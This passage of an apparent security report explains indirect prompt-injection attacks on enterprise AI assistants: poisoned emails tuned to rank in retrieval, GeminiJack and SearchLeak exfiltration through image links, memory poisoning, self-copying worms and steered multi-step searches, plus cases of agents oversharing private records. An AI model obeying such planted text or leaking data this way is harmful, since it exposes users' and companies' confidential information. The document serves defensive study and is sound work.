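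Newer and larger embedding models offered no protection. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all eight models the researchers tried, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. However, they compared the eight on a single collection of financial questions and used one small open model for the other ten collections. Nobody has tested all eight models on all eleven collections.

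The prefixes were also cheap, at $0.21 each with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. At the lower price, an attacker would pay $21 to cover a hundred likely questions.

### From the search result to stolen keys

An attack needs more than retrieval to succeed, so Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after a malicious email was retrieved. They used the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. A language model wrote ten questions that this employee might ask, for example about how a deal moves through checkout and broker confirmation. For each question, the researchers planted one malicious email among the genuine ones.

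In the most serious test, several cooperating agents handled the question, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One searched the mail and others wrote and ran code. The planted email aimed to make them run a program that would send out SSH keys, the files that let their holder log in to a company's servers. This worked in 80% of runs with the best version of the email, which combined the prefix with the question itself. (The abstract puts it at "over 80%", but the detailed results give 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 points.)

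A single GPT-4o agent with the same abilities did so in only 2 to 4% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code in the team trusted what another agent gave it, since it had seen neither the email nor the employee's question. They did not test this explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may refuse more often. That would not change the retrieval results, because the language model is not used to calculate the scores.

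Another result from the Enron test matters more to an ordinary company than the 80%. An email that simply opened with the employee's question ranked in the top five every time in the team test and in three of the four single-agent tests. In the fourth, it did so about 60% of the time. One person's mailbox holds far fewer texts than a collection of millions of web passages, and the attacker there mainly had to guess the question and could do without the tuned prefix.

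### What the attacker has to know

The first of the study's two large assumptions is that the outsider can guess the employee's question, because the researchers built each prefix for one known question. The exact wording matters less than the subject. Agents often rewrote the question before searching, and the tuned emails still came up nearly every time. An outsider can guess that a refrigeration firm's salespeople ask about prices, delivery times and service contracts. A question about the planned purchase of a competitor is much harder to guess, though the injected message doesn't have to match that question if it can make the assistant search again.

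The second assumption is that the attacker can query the embedding model the company uses. Anyone can buy access to OpenAI's models, but companies seldom announce which one their assistant uses. Chang and colleagues tested prefixes built on one model against searches that ran on another. Those built on OpenAI's model still succeeded 74% of the time on average. A prefix built on the smallest of Alibaba's open models succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. A wrong guess can make the attack fail or barely weaken it, depending on the pair of models. Chang and colleagues think a successful attacker will probably need a good guess at the target's model.

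They also tried three defences that act on the search itself:

- Rewording the employee's question before the search lowered the success rate by less than 10% on most collections. When the researchers built the prefix against several wordings at once, the loss disappeared.
- A filter on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, did pick out the malicious texts at first. A simple change to the texts brought their scores below those of the genuine documents.
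- Blanking out random words in stored texts had almost no effect, since a few surviving words of the prefix were often enough. Many of those words look harmless, and the commonest in the financial collection was "business".

These tests used an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, which is the right standard for a defence that a vendor would describe in public. The perplexity filter would still catch some attempts by a careless attacker.

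### Keyword search and reranking

Chang and colleagues tested only searches that rank by embeddings. They say they did not test hybrid search, which adds keyword matching, or reranking, which re-scores the shortlist, so the figure of nearly 100% may not hold for products that use either.

Hybrid search could help because of how it merges the keyword and embedding rankings. One common method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list in which it appears and adds the points. A text that ranks first by embedding but shares no keywords with the question gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A genuine passage that ranks tenth on both lists gets 2/70, or about 0.029. A text that relies on a prefix of oddly assorted words could therefore rank below many mediocre passages.

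The protection is weaker against someone who has guessed the question, because the keywords are in the question. A text that came first on both lists would score about 0.033 and rank first overall. The protection a reranker gives is harder to assess. It processes the question and the passage together, and may give a low score to a passage that contains nothing useful. An attacker could respond by writing a decent answer to the question and putting the instructions after it.

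EchoLeak is the best evidence from a working product. Aim's email got through Copilot's hybrid search without a tuned prefix, but there is no success rate to compare with Chang and colleagues' figures. For now, hybrid search and reranking will probably make the attack less reliable, though they can't be counted on to stop it.

### Waiting in the index

Any question anyone asks could retrieve an injected message for as long as it stays in the index, whereas an ordinary phishing email is read once and an employee can deal with it by deleting it.

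If each question has a small chance p of fetching the message, and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of n questions fetches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one question in a thousand would fetch the stranger's email, and each of Calder's salespeople asks the assistant 20 questions per working day. Nadia asks 400 questions in a month of 20 working days, so the chance that at least one fetches the email from her mailbox is about 33%. If the stranger had used the enquiry form on Calder's website instead, the text would be in the CRM, which all twelve salespeople search. Together they ask 4,800 questions a month, so the chance would be more than 99%.

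The comparison holds for any small p, although the figures are invented and real questions are not independent, since people often ask the same things. A shared record multiplies the attacker's chances by the number of people who search it. It also adds to the damage, because each of those people may have access to different files. The origin is harder to trace too, because the form entry may be months old by the time something leaks, and its author may have given a false name.

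### Spread from one user to another

An injected message can also copy itself, because one assistant's output can become another's input. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave an early demonstration in a 2024 laboratory experiment, in which they built a worm for AI email assistants called Morris II. They wrote a malicious email instructing the assistant that read it to repeat the instructions in its reply. The reply then entered the recipient's stored mail, where that person's assistant could retrieve it and send the instructions on again.

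The worm's weak point was retrieval: its emails opened with harmless introductions to companies to help searches find them, but in Chang and colleagues' own setup, searches almost never returned such emails. When the email was tuned, the search found it every time. GPT-4o then put a phishing link into the outgoing mail in 84% of runs but copied the worm's instructions in only 18%. The smaller GPT-4o mini copied them in 64%. Nobody followed these emails to a second mailbox, so the figures cover only how often the models made the first copy, and it is unknown whether the worm would have kept spreading.

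A company's assistant that can write to shared records can spread an injection with less effort than that. At Calder, the stranger's email is in Nadia's mailbox, where only her assistant can find it, but her assistant can also update the CRM. If the email induces it to paste the instructions into a customer's entry, the other eleven salespeople's assistants can fetch them too, from a record that a colleague seems to have written.

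### Saved in memory

Many assistants keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that they load into later conversations. If an injected message is saved in those notes, it no longer has to rank high enough in a search to be retrieved. The assistant reads its memory every time, whereas the search has to find an indexed email again for each question.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (18 August 2026) describes this kind of attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer product. The user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's text to its memory, where it stayed until the user deleted it by hand. The usual steps after a break-in (changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device) did not remove it. In one demonstration, the saved text made Copilot tell the user that a known software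 flaw posed no risk.

CoSnitch also included a link that ran an attacker's request as soon as the user clicked it, and a way to send out data from connected services such as Gmail. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped fixes eight months later, on the day of publication. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited the flaws. It writes about the danger to enterprises, but it tested the consumer product.

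The workplace version had a similar weakness. According to a summary on daily.dev, a speaker at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore showed that an indirect injection could write false memories into Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the attacker also had a way to send data out, a single compromise could plant a memory that leaked data from any later conversation. Microsoft fixed these flaws in early 2026.

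Some businesses now use memory poisoning for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button gives the visitor's assistant a prompt meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. None of these prompts was designed to obtain confidential files, but planting text in other people's assistants is already ordinary enough that firms in 14 industries have tried it, with free tools that automate the work.

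## How an attacker's words decide which internal records are fetched

An injected message can expose only what is in the context with it. If the stranger's email turns up beside four product manuals, there is little to steal. Much therefore depends on which other records the assistant fetches, and an outsider's message can end up beside sensitive ones in three ways:

- The employee's own question retrieves the message and the sensitive records together.
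- The assistant builds its search query partly from a message it is dealing with, for example when it drafts a reply, so the sender's words help choose the records.
- The message tells the assistant to run further searches, and the assistant runs them.

Attacks can combine these, but the distinction matters because a message that only influences a query needs no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions won't flag it.

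### What the employee's own question brings in

EchoLeak relied on the employee's question, which Aim did not choose. Aim chose the headings in its email, but the email contained no instructions to run new searches.

The sender still has some influence over which records the search returns with the message. A search returns passages close to one question, so they tend to share a subject. If a section of the email is headed as a guide to parental leave, the search will usually return it with the leave policy, which is worth little to an attacker. It would return a section about acquisitions far less often, because few employees ask about them, but the passages returned with that section would probably be worth stealing. A long email with many headings can cover both subjects.

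How much material an attacker can reach also depends on how widely the assistant searches for its user. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to draft a status update for a manager. The agent may go through the inbox, calendar, to-do list and notes in a single run. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, tests whether agents that fetch several records at once can separate the details they need from the sensitive ones. Broad searches help the employee, but they also expose more material to any injected message they retrieve.

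### When the sender's words enter the query

Suppose Nadia opens the stranger's enquiry and asks her assistant to draft a reply. Her request doesn't mention hotels or cold rooms, so the assistant has to take the subject of its search from the email. The query is then

q = g(user request, message text)

where g stands for whatever the software does to turn the two texts into a query. It may join them and embed the result, or have the language model write a short query. It may also pick out the names in the email and look each one up. In every case a stranger wrote one of the two inputs, and usually the longer one.

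*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on an email assistant. The attacker, Bob, can send email to the user, Alice, but can't read any of her data. He emails her to propose a meeting and hides an instruction about a project's revenue in the message. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant embeds her request together with Bob's email, searches her mailbox and finds that the revenue is $7 million. Its draft suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice checks the draft, sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, and Bob reads the revenue from the date.

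The same thing can happen in a document that Alice and Bob write together. Bob hides text in it requesting a figure, and when Alice asks the assistant to improve a passage, the assistant draws on files that only Alice can open. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the assistant can't tell Bob's request from an honest one. Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in nearly the same words, and the two requests would differ in who made them.

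Bob's email names the project, which gets the revenue figure retrieved, and contains a hidden instruction, which gets the figure into the reply in disguise. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) similarly splits an attacker's directly typed query into an anchor, which steers the search, and an instruction, which is aimed at the model that writes the answer. Bob could leave out the instruction and still get the figure into the context. The model might then put it in the draft simply because it answers the email.

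Ordinary products already search this way. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai showed how Gemini, Google's AI assistant, could draft replies in Gmail. In his example, reported by TechSpot, a friend asks for advice on a road trip from Colorado to Utah. Gemini looks up Pichai's notes in Google Drive and searches his old emails for reservation details. The friend's email determines what Gemini looks for, though he means no harm. In May 2026, Google also gave Gmail's "Help me write" feature access to material in Drive, according to *Google adds Drive context and tone matching to 'Help me write'* (Payne, 2026).

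### A project name in an enquiry

Calder is planning to buy a competitor, under the code name Heron. The stranger has heard the name from a former employee. Suppose the stranger's email contains no hidden text this time, only the enquiry about a small hotel and a sentence asking whether Heron will affect deliveries.

This example uses embeddings of two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about cold rooms for hotels, and the second how much it is about Heron. Nadia's "draft a reply" names no subject, so the query's embedding depends on the email. It is (1, 0) without the extra sentence and (0.6, 0.8) with it. All the embeddings have length 1, so a passage's score is found by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the query and adding the products. Once the email mentions Heron, the memo scores 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.94. To keep the table short, the assistant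 in this example fetches two passages (K = 2) instead of its usual five.

| Record | Embedding | Score without "Heron" | Score with "Heron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list for small cold rooms | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96, fetched | 0.80 |
| Notes on a hotel deal the competitor also bid for | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80, fetched | 0.96, fetched |
| Memo on how much to offer for the competitor | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.94, fetched |

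One sentence from the stranger makes the assistant fetch the memo instead of the price list. The memo is in a folder that all staff can open, so the assistant can fetch it for Nadia. Whether the memo's contents reach the stranger depends on what the model puts in the draft and how carefully Nadia reads that draft. Even a reply saying that Heron won't affect deliveries would confirm that the project exists.

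A more specific request from Nadia would make this harder. Suppose the software embeds the request and the email separately, as r and m, and takes a weighted average:

q = (1 − w)r + wm

Here w is the email's share of the weight. Dividing by the length of q changes every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A record d then ranks above a record d′ when

w(m·d − m·d′) > (1 − w)(r·d′ − r·d)

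The left side is the advantage the email gives d, and the right side is the advantage the request gives d′. "Draft a reply" is about equally close to every record, so the right side is near zero and the email decides the ranking even if its weight is small. If Nadia had asked for a reply quoting prices for small cold rooms, r would be about (1, 0). The memo would then displace the price list only if 0.136w > 0.68(1 − w), which requires the email to have more than five-sixths of the weight. Software that joins the two texts before embedding them won't follow this formula exactly, but a long email joined to a short request could still have most of the influence.

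Keyword search probably helps an attacker who includes a code name, because it usually gives rare words more weight than common ones, and code names are rare by design. It can work against the oddly worded prefixes that Chang and colleagues tested, though. The attacker also has to know the code name, or at least a word that appears in the right records and in few others.

### Few direct measurements

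No published experiment seems to have changed only the wording of an incoming email and counted which genuine company records a reply-drafting assistant fetches. The position paper by Bhatt and colleagues gives no success rate for its email attack.

The closest measurement is in *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a fixed piece of text to other people's questions, as a compromised browser plugin might, and planted five passages in the collection that matched the added text. The search returned five passages per question. At least 99% of the retrieved passages were planted on two of the three question sets, and 84% were on the third, MS MARCO. When the researchers instead left the questions alone and planted passages that weren't written for any particular question, those passages made up between 0 and 2.4% of the results.

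The added text included an instruction, but an embedding model doesn't carry out instructions, so the change in the results must have come from the words themselves. This supports the idea that a few added words can take over a search whose main question is about something else. The experiment differs from Calder's case because each planted passage opened with the same question as the added text, whereas nobody wrote Calder's memo to match a stranger's email. The comparison also changed both the passages and the query, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the query. The researchers also tested altered questions on an untouched collection, but they scored the model's answers, not the retrieved passages.

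*The Good and The Bad* (2024) tested an attacker who was a direct user of an assistant with access to real private records, the Enron emails. Queries containing phrases that commonly come before personal details, such as a phone number, retrieved emails with such details. With 250 queries, the researchers extracted 107 pieces of personal information. Each query also told the model to repeat what the search had returned, and the model was small and is now several generations old. But the phrases that matched the records acted on the search, and a newer language model wouldn't change that.

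Six tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) test what a model does after retrieval, when it has a confidential record in its context and has to answer someone who shouldn't see it. In each task, a customer asks an ordinary question whose answer is next to a confidential field, such as the company's discount guidance or its estimate of how likely the customer is to leave. The agent has to answer without revealing the value or denying that it exists.

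Even without an attacker, current models can fetch a sensitive record for an innocent request and send it to the wrong person. In a case from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to provide an update on job applicants before a hiring meeting. It found a background-check note in Gmail and Google Docs that mentioned a candidate's 2017 misdemeanour, and it included the misdemeanour in an email to the hiring manager, who was not supposed to receive that information. This is a single test case, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

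### GeminiJack

When an injected message can trigger new searches, the data it collects doesn't depend on how a user words a question. Noma, the company that found ForcedLeak, demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack it called GeminiJack. The attack targeted Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for businesses, and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search tools.

A company that uses Gemini Enterprise first chooses which sources it may search, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs. From then on, according to Noma's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the assistant has "persistent access" to those sources for every user's queries. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's description of the attack:

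1. An outsider shares a document with someone at the company, or sends an email or calendar invitation. It contains instructions to search for terms such as "budget", "finance" or "acquisition" and to put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server.
2. An employee later searches for something routine, such as the budget plans for the fourth quarter.
3. Gemini retrieves the planted text along with the genuine results. It treats the instructions as search requests and runs them across all the Workspace sources it has permission to use.
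4. Gemini includes the image in its answer, and the employee's browser requests it, which delivers the results to the attacker.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the employee also received the budget information, so there was little reason for suspicion.

Much as in EchoLeak, the assistant first retrieved planted text about budgets when somebody asked about them. The additional searches let the attacker take more than that question had retrieved, because the assistant could look for acquisition papers while answering it. They also meant that the attacker needed no inside knowledge. The stranger who wrote to Calder had to know the name Heron to influence a reply, but an attacker using instructions like GeminiJack's would need only the word "acquisition". SecurityWeek gives "confidential", "legal", "salary" and "API key" as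 other terms an attacker could have chosen, and almost any company has records containing some of these.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate, and Noma demonstrated the theft in a video. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that the flaw affected millions of users. "Affected" must mean "exposed" here, because OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records that Google fixed the flaw before anyone reported harm.

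Noma reported the problem to Google in May 2025 according to SecurityWeek, or in June according to Infosecurity Magazine. The date format may explain the difference, because Paganini gives the date as 05/06/25, which means 6 May to Americans and 5 June to most other people. Google confirmed receipt in August and worked with Noma on a repair, which was in place by November. Noma published its findings on 8 December.

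Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also completely separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer shares Gemini Enterprise's language-model workflows or retrieval. Noma's post says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content, but Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media for *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Levi could not say whether Google now cleans the retrieved text or has restructured the retrieval itself. If it only cleans the text, a differently worded message might still get through.

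Google has since added a control that addresses unwanted searches more directly. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's agent platform now checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and plain-language rules before running them. This check could in principle block a search for acquisition papers when the employee had asked about budgets, but the university does not present it as a fix for GeminiJack.

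### SearchLeak: a link that contained the query

The attacker in SearchLeak used a link and didn't need to get a message into the index. The address of Copilot's enterprise search page can include a query, so a link can open the page with the search already filled in. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated this text as instructions as well as search terms, and carried them out as soon as the page opened. In the formula for q, the attacker wrote the whole query and the employee only clicked the link. The link led to Microsoft's real site, so there was no obvious reason for security tools that check links to block it.

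In the demonstration, the link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and copy its subject line into the address of an image. Services often put login codes in subject lines, and Varonis used one as its example. Copilot had a defence against such images that turned any active code in an answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it came in, so it sent the image request to Bing before the defence took effect, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server.

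Varonis writes that an attacker could have obtained anything the employee had access to, including salary information and acquisition plans. This is a reasonable inference from Copilot's permissions, although the demonstration extracted only a subject line. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical and has fixed it. Varonis also reported RovoBlast, a one-click attack on the assistant made by Atlassian, the company behind Jira. That assistant can search Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 as well as Atlassian's own products, so a single link could start searches in several vendors' systems.

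Unlike an email already in the index, a link works only if someone clicks it. But it lets the attacker run exactly the search they want, close to when they want, without having to outrank genuine records for a place in the top K.

### How one search leads to the next

If an assistant fetches K passages per search, B searches can return at most B × K different passages. At Calder, ten searches with K = 5 would return at most 50. Ten searches on the same subject would return far fewer, because many passages would repeat. Searches that build on earlier results return more different passages, because the assistant can search for things that earlier passages only mentioned.

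Suppose an injected message makes Nadia's assistant search for "acquisition". The first results include an agenda that mentions Heron and the name of a law firm. A search for Heron then finds the memo on how much to offer, and a search for the law firm finds a letter about the competitor's debts, which doesn't contain the word "acquisition". The attacker knew neither name when writing the message. Some systems follow stored links between related records and can reach such documents without a new search.

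*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes how assistants search repeatedly in ordinary use. The user supplies only the first question, and the assistant writes the later queries itself. What it retrieves can change its next query and its decision to stop searching. *Connect the Dots* (2026) studies repeated search as an attack. The attacker is an ordinary user who has a limited number of queries and chooses them to extract as much of a document collection as possible.

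In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well planted documents can steer an agent's later searches. One document matched a search the agent was likely to make and recommended a follow-up search on an obscure subject. Only the researchers' documents covered that subject, so the follow-up search found another planted document, which recommended a further search. The last document in the chain supplied a false answer.

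This chain got the agent to give the false answer to between 23 and 78% of questions, depending on the model and question set. With two models trained to reason at length, the chain succeeded on 23 to 57% of questions, while no attack in the main comparison that tried to plant the answer in one step exceeded 10%. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the chain succeeded on 62 to 78% and the one-step attacks on at most 21%. The chain's advantage was smallest with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where on one question set the chain reached 66% and a one-step attack 46%.

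These are wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, not leaks of private records. Choi and colleagues also designed their documents after watching the agent's searches through its public interface, which a stranger couldn't do with Calder's assistant. All four models were open ones from 2024 and early 2025. But the method of steering does carry over to company data. The documents steered the searches by recommending them, much as a genuine document might refer the reader to another file. A filter that catches direct commands could easily miss such recommendations.

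An attacker who can see the results can do more than one who relies on a message written in advance. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse AI agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher, who did not own an agent called Ash, claimed to be in a hurry and asked it for a list of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and most of the records had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the messages, Ash provided it for nine of them.

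Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then disclosed the whole email containing it. The researchers chose these individual cases because something went wrong, and they spoke to the agents directly instead of planting text for a search to find. The cases still show how a harmless-looking list helps an outsider decide what to ask for next.

ChatMate gave an attacker this kind of control over Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published in August by the research group of the security company Rubrik, describes the attack. Once a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker could send prompts in the user's session, read Copilot's complete answers and decide what to ask next, with no further action from the user. Lahav calls this remote prompt execution. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a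 CVSS score of 8.8.

ChatMate needed much more than a well-worded document, because the attack also had to escape the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code. Lahav acknowledges that it worked on a principle closely related to that of Reprompt, the earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, in which the attacker's server sent follow-up instructions that depended on Copilot's earlier answers. In ChatMate, a person read the answers and typed the next prompt, so the attacker didn't have to guess in advance what a company's records contained. At Calder, the first prompt could ask what Nadia has been working on.

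### Assistants that search before anyone asks

Some assistants watch for new emails, messages and calendar events, then look up related records and offer help without being asked. The agent in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) works this way on a simulated phone, where it observes the user's actions and incoming notifications. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could also act on a timer. Every 30 minutes, the software prompted them to go through a checklist, which might include replying to an email. But the timers often failed, and the agents seldom used them to pursue work on their own.

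An assistant that responds to each new email also improves an attacker's odds. An email in Nadia's mailbox normally has no effect until one of her questions happens to retrieve it. If Calder turned on automatic drafts, the email's arrival would start a search, even while Nadia was out visiting her customer. The user request in q = g(user request, message text) would be the same standing instruction every time, so only the sender's text would vary from one search to the next.

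The risk grows further if the assistant sends its replies before anyone sees them. *ATAG* (2025), a method for mapping threats to AI applications, analyzes a possible attack on an automatic email responder. The attacker disguises instructions as an urgent task, and the agent that drafts the reply searches the mailbox with terms the attacker supplied. It then puts the senders, subjects and opening lines of the emails it finds into the reply. The analysis does not include a success rate.

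*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a later version of the Morris II experiment, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. The malicious email copied itself and made the assistant add sensitive items from its context to the next message. The researchers followed this through 20 successive steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both actions still worked nearly every time, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell to 64%. Chang and colleagues' tests left open whether the worm could keep spreading. These results suggest that it could have in the right conditions, though both models have long since been replaced.

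An outsider can also benefit from private records without receiving any of them. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang and colleagues tested assistants that recommend products and services without being asked. The seller knew nothing about the user and controlled only the text about its own offer, where it included general directions to connect the offer with whatever the assistant knew about the user. The assistant, running on GPT-5, then looked up the user's needs and past experience and used them to argue for the seller's product.

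These directions raised the share of simulated users who accepted the offer by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments tested, compared with neutral text about the same product. Real people may be harder to persuade. The seller's text contained no facts about the user, and the assistant found the relevant ones itself.

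## Why checking the user's permissions does not stop the leak

In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the assistant read only records that the employee using it had the right to open. Companies keep detailed lists of who may open which records, and an assistant with delegated permissions follows those lists. Checking permissions did not prevent either leak because it establishes only whether the employee may open a record, not who wanted it opened.

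### What the usual check leaves out

For a user u and a record d, the usual rule is:

the assistant may read d if u may read d

Suppose the stranger's email to Calder contains an instruction like GeminiJack's, to search for the word "acquisition".

1. Nadia asks which cold rooms would suit a small hotel. The search covers everything she may open, including the stranger's email, because it is in her mailbox.
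2. The model reads the email and starts a search for "acquisition". The software runs it with Nadia's rights, because she is the one signed in.
3. The search returns the memo on how much to offer for the competitor. All staff can open that folder, so Nadia can too.
4. The model puts the figure in its answer. Nadia may see the figure, so there is no reason to withhold it from her.

At every step u is Nadia, a real employee with valid rights. The rule does not mention the stranger, although the second search would not have happened without the stranger's words. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, makes the same point about low-classification documents, which can carry harmful instructions even if their author has few rights.

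Tighter permissions would help at step 3, where Calder could restrict access to the folder. They can't remove the problem, because Nadia needs most of the records she can open, and an attacker can use an injected message to request those.

A filter that looks only at the text cannot fully solve the problem either. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove this with two imagined runs in which the model reads exactly the same words. In one, the words come from someone entitled to the action they request, and in the other, from an attacker. A filter that always gives the same decision for the same text must either refuse the first person or obey the attacker. Real attackers seldom write exactly what an honest colleague would, so a filter can still catch many of them. But to tell the two runs apart, the software has to record who wrote the words, and it has to do so outside the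 model.

### Slack AI in 2024

Slack, a workplace messaging service, relied on the usual rule when it answered a bug report in August 2024. Every member of a company's workspace can read its public channels, including those they haven't joined, but only members of a private channel can read it. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes Slack AI as a chat search over the public and private data its user can access.

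PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how the security company used this search to attack a user. The attacker needed an account in the workspace but no access to the victim's private channels. They created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. The victim had saved an API key (a secret code that gives programs access to a service) in a private channel and later asked Slack AI for it.

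The search fetched both the key and the attacker's message. Slack AI then displayed what looked like an error, with a link for logging in again, and put the key in the link's address. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the attack on 14 August. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members can search and view messages in public channels, whether or not they have joined them, and called this "intended behavior". On 20 August, PromptArmor published its findings and Slack released a patch. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It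 said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack was right about the search. The victim was allowed to read both the attacker's public message and the private key, so Slack AI could fetch both. Slack did not say that the leak was intended, but its reply covered only access to each message separately, not how one message could affect the way Slack AI used the other.

The attack was narrower than EchoLeak because the attacker needed an account and the victim had to click a link. The account may have become unnecessary on the day of PromptArmor's report, when Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. PromptArmor had finished testing before this change, but thought it highly likely that an outsider could now hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it.

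### Hardy's compiler

Security researchers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file in which to save debugging information. The compiler also saved statistics about its use in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.

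Tymshare kept its billing records in a directory the compiler could write to. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging information. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program led to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the idea to four conditions, and an injection at Calder also meets all four.

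| Condition | Tymshare | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| The requester lacks a right | The customer may not write to the billing file | The stranger may not read the memo |
| The deputy has it | The compiler may write to that file | Nadia's assistant may read the memo |
| The requester sends a request | The customer names the file | The stranger's email asks for a search |
| The deputy uses the right as a result | The compiler overwrites the file | The assistant fetches the memo |

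The third row fits least well because Tymshare's customer ran the compiler directly, whereas the stranger can't open Calder's assistant and has to wait for a search to retrieve the email. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the two attacks separately and reserves "confused deputy" for a signed-in user who gets an agent to use rights that the user lacks. Nadia's case doesn't meet that definition, since she is allowed to read the memo. The wider definition is more useful here because it compares the deputy's rights with those of whoever caused the action, which the usual check doesn't do.

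Tymshare found the flaw hard to fix. It could have blocked the compiler from saving debugging information in the compiler's own directory, but somebody might have had a legitimate reason to put it there. It could have blocked the billing file by name, but then it would have had to change the compiler whenever it added another sensitive file. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the customer's rights to write debugging information and its own to write statistics, but had no way to tell the operating system which rights to apply in each case.

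Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the program a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't have given one to the program.

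### Why an assistant is harder to repair

The command for choosing an authority could work because the compiler's programmers knew whose purpose each file write in the code served. A language model's code has no place where a programmer could know this. The model reads Nadia's question and the stranger's email in one context, and the search query it writes includes no record of whose words led to it.

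For this reason David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can mitigate an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model David C advises them to try to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use for a language model.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists other differences from the operating-system case. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary between runs, and its authority comes through a chain of people and programs.

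Capabilities suit a search assistant less well than they suited the compiler. Tymshare's customer knew which file to name, but Nadia asks a question partly because she doesn't know which file has the answer. Handing over capabilities for every file that might contain it would amount to delegated permissions again. If her question concerns only one customer, she could hand over a capability for just that customer's account, but somebody would have to build an assistant that works this way. Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforces capabilities all the way from the person to the tool.

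### Is scope violation a new flaw?

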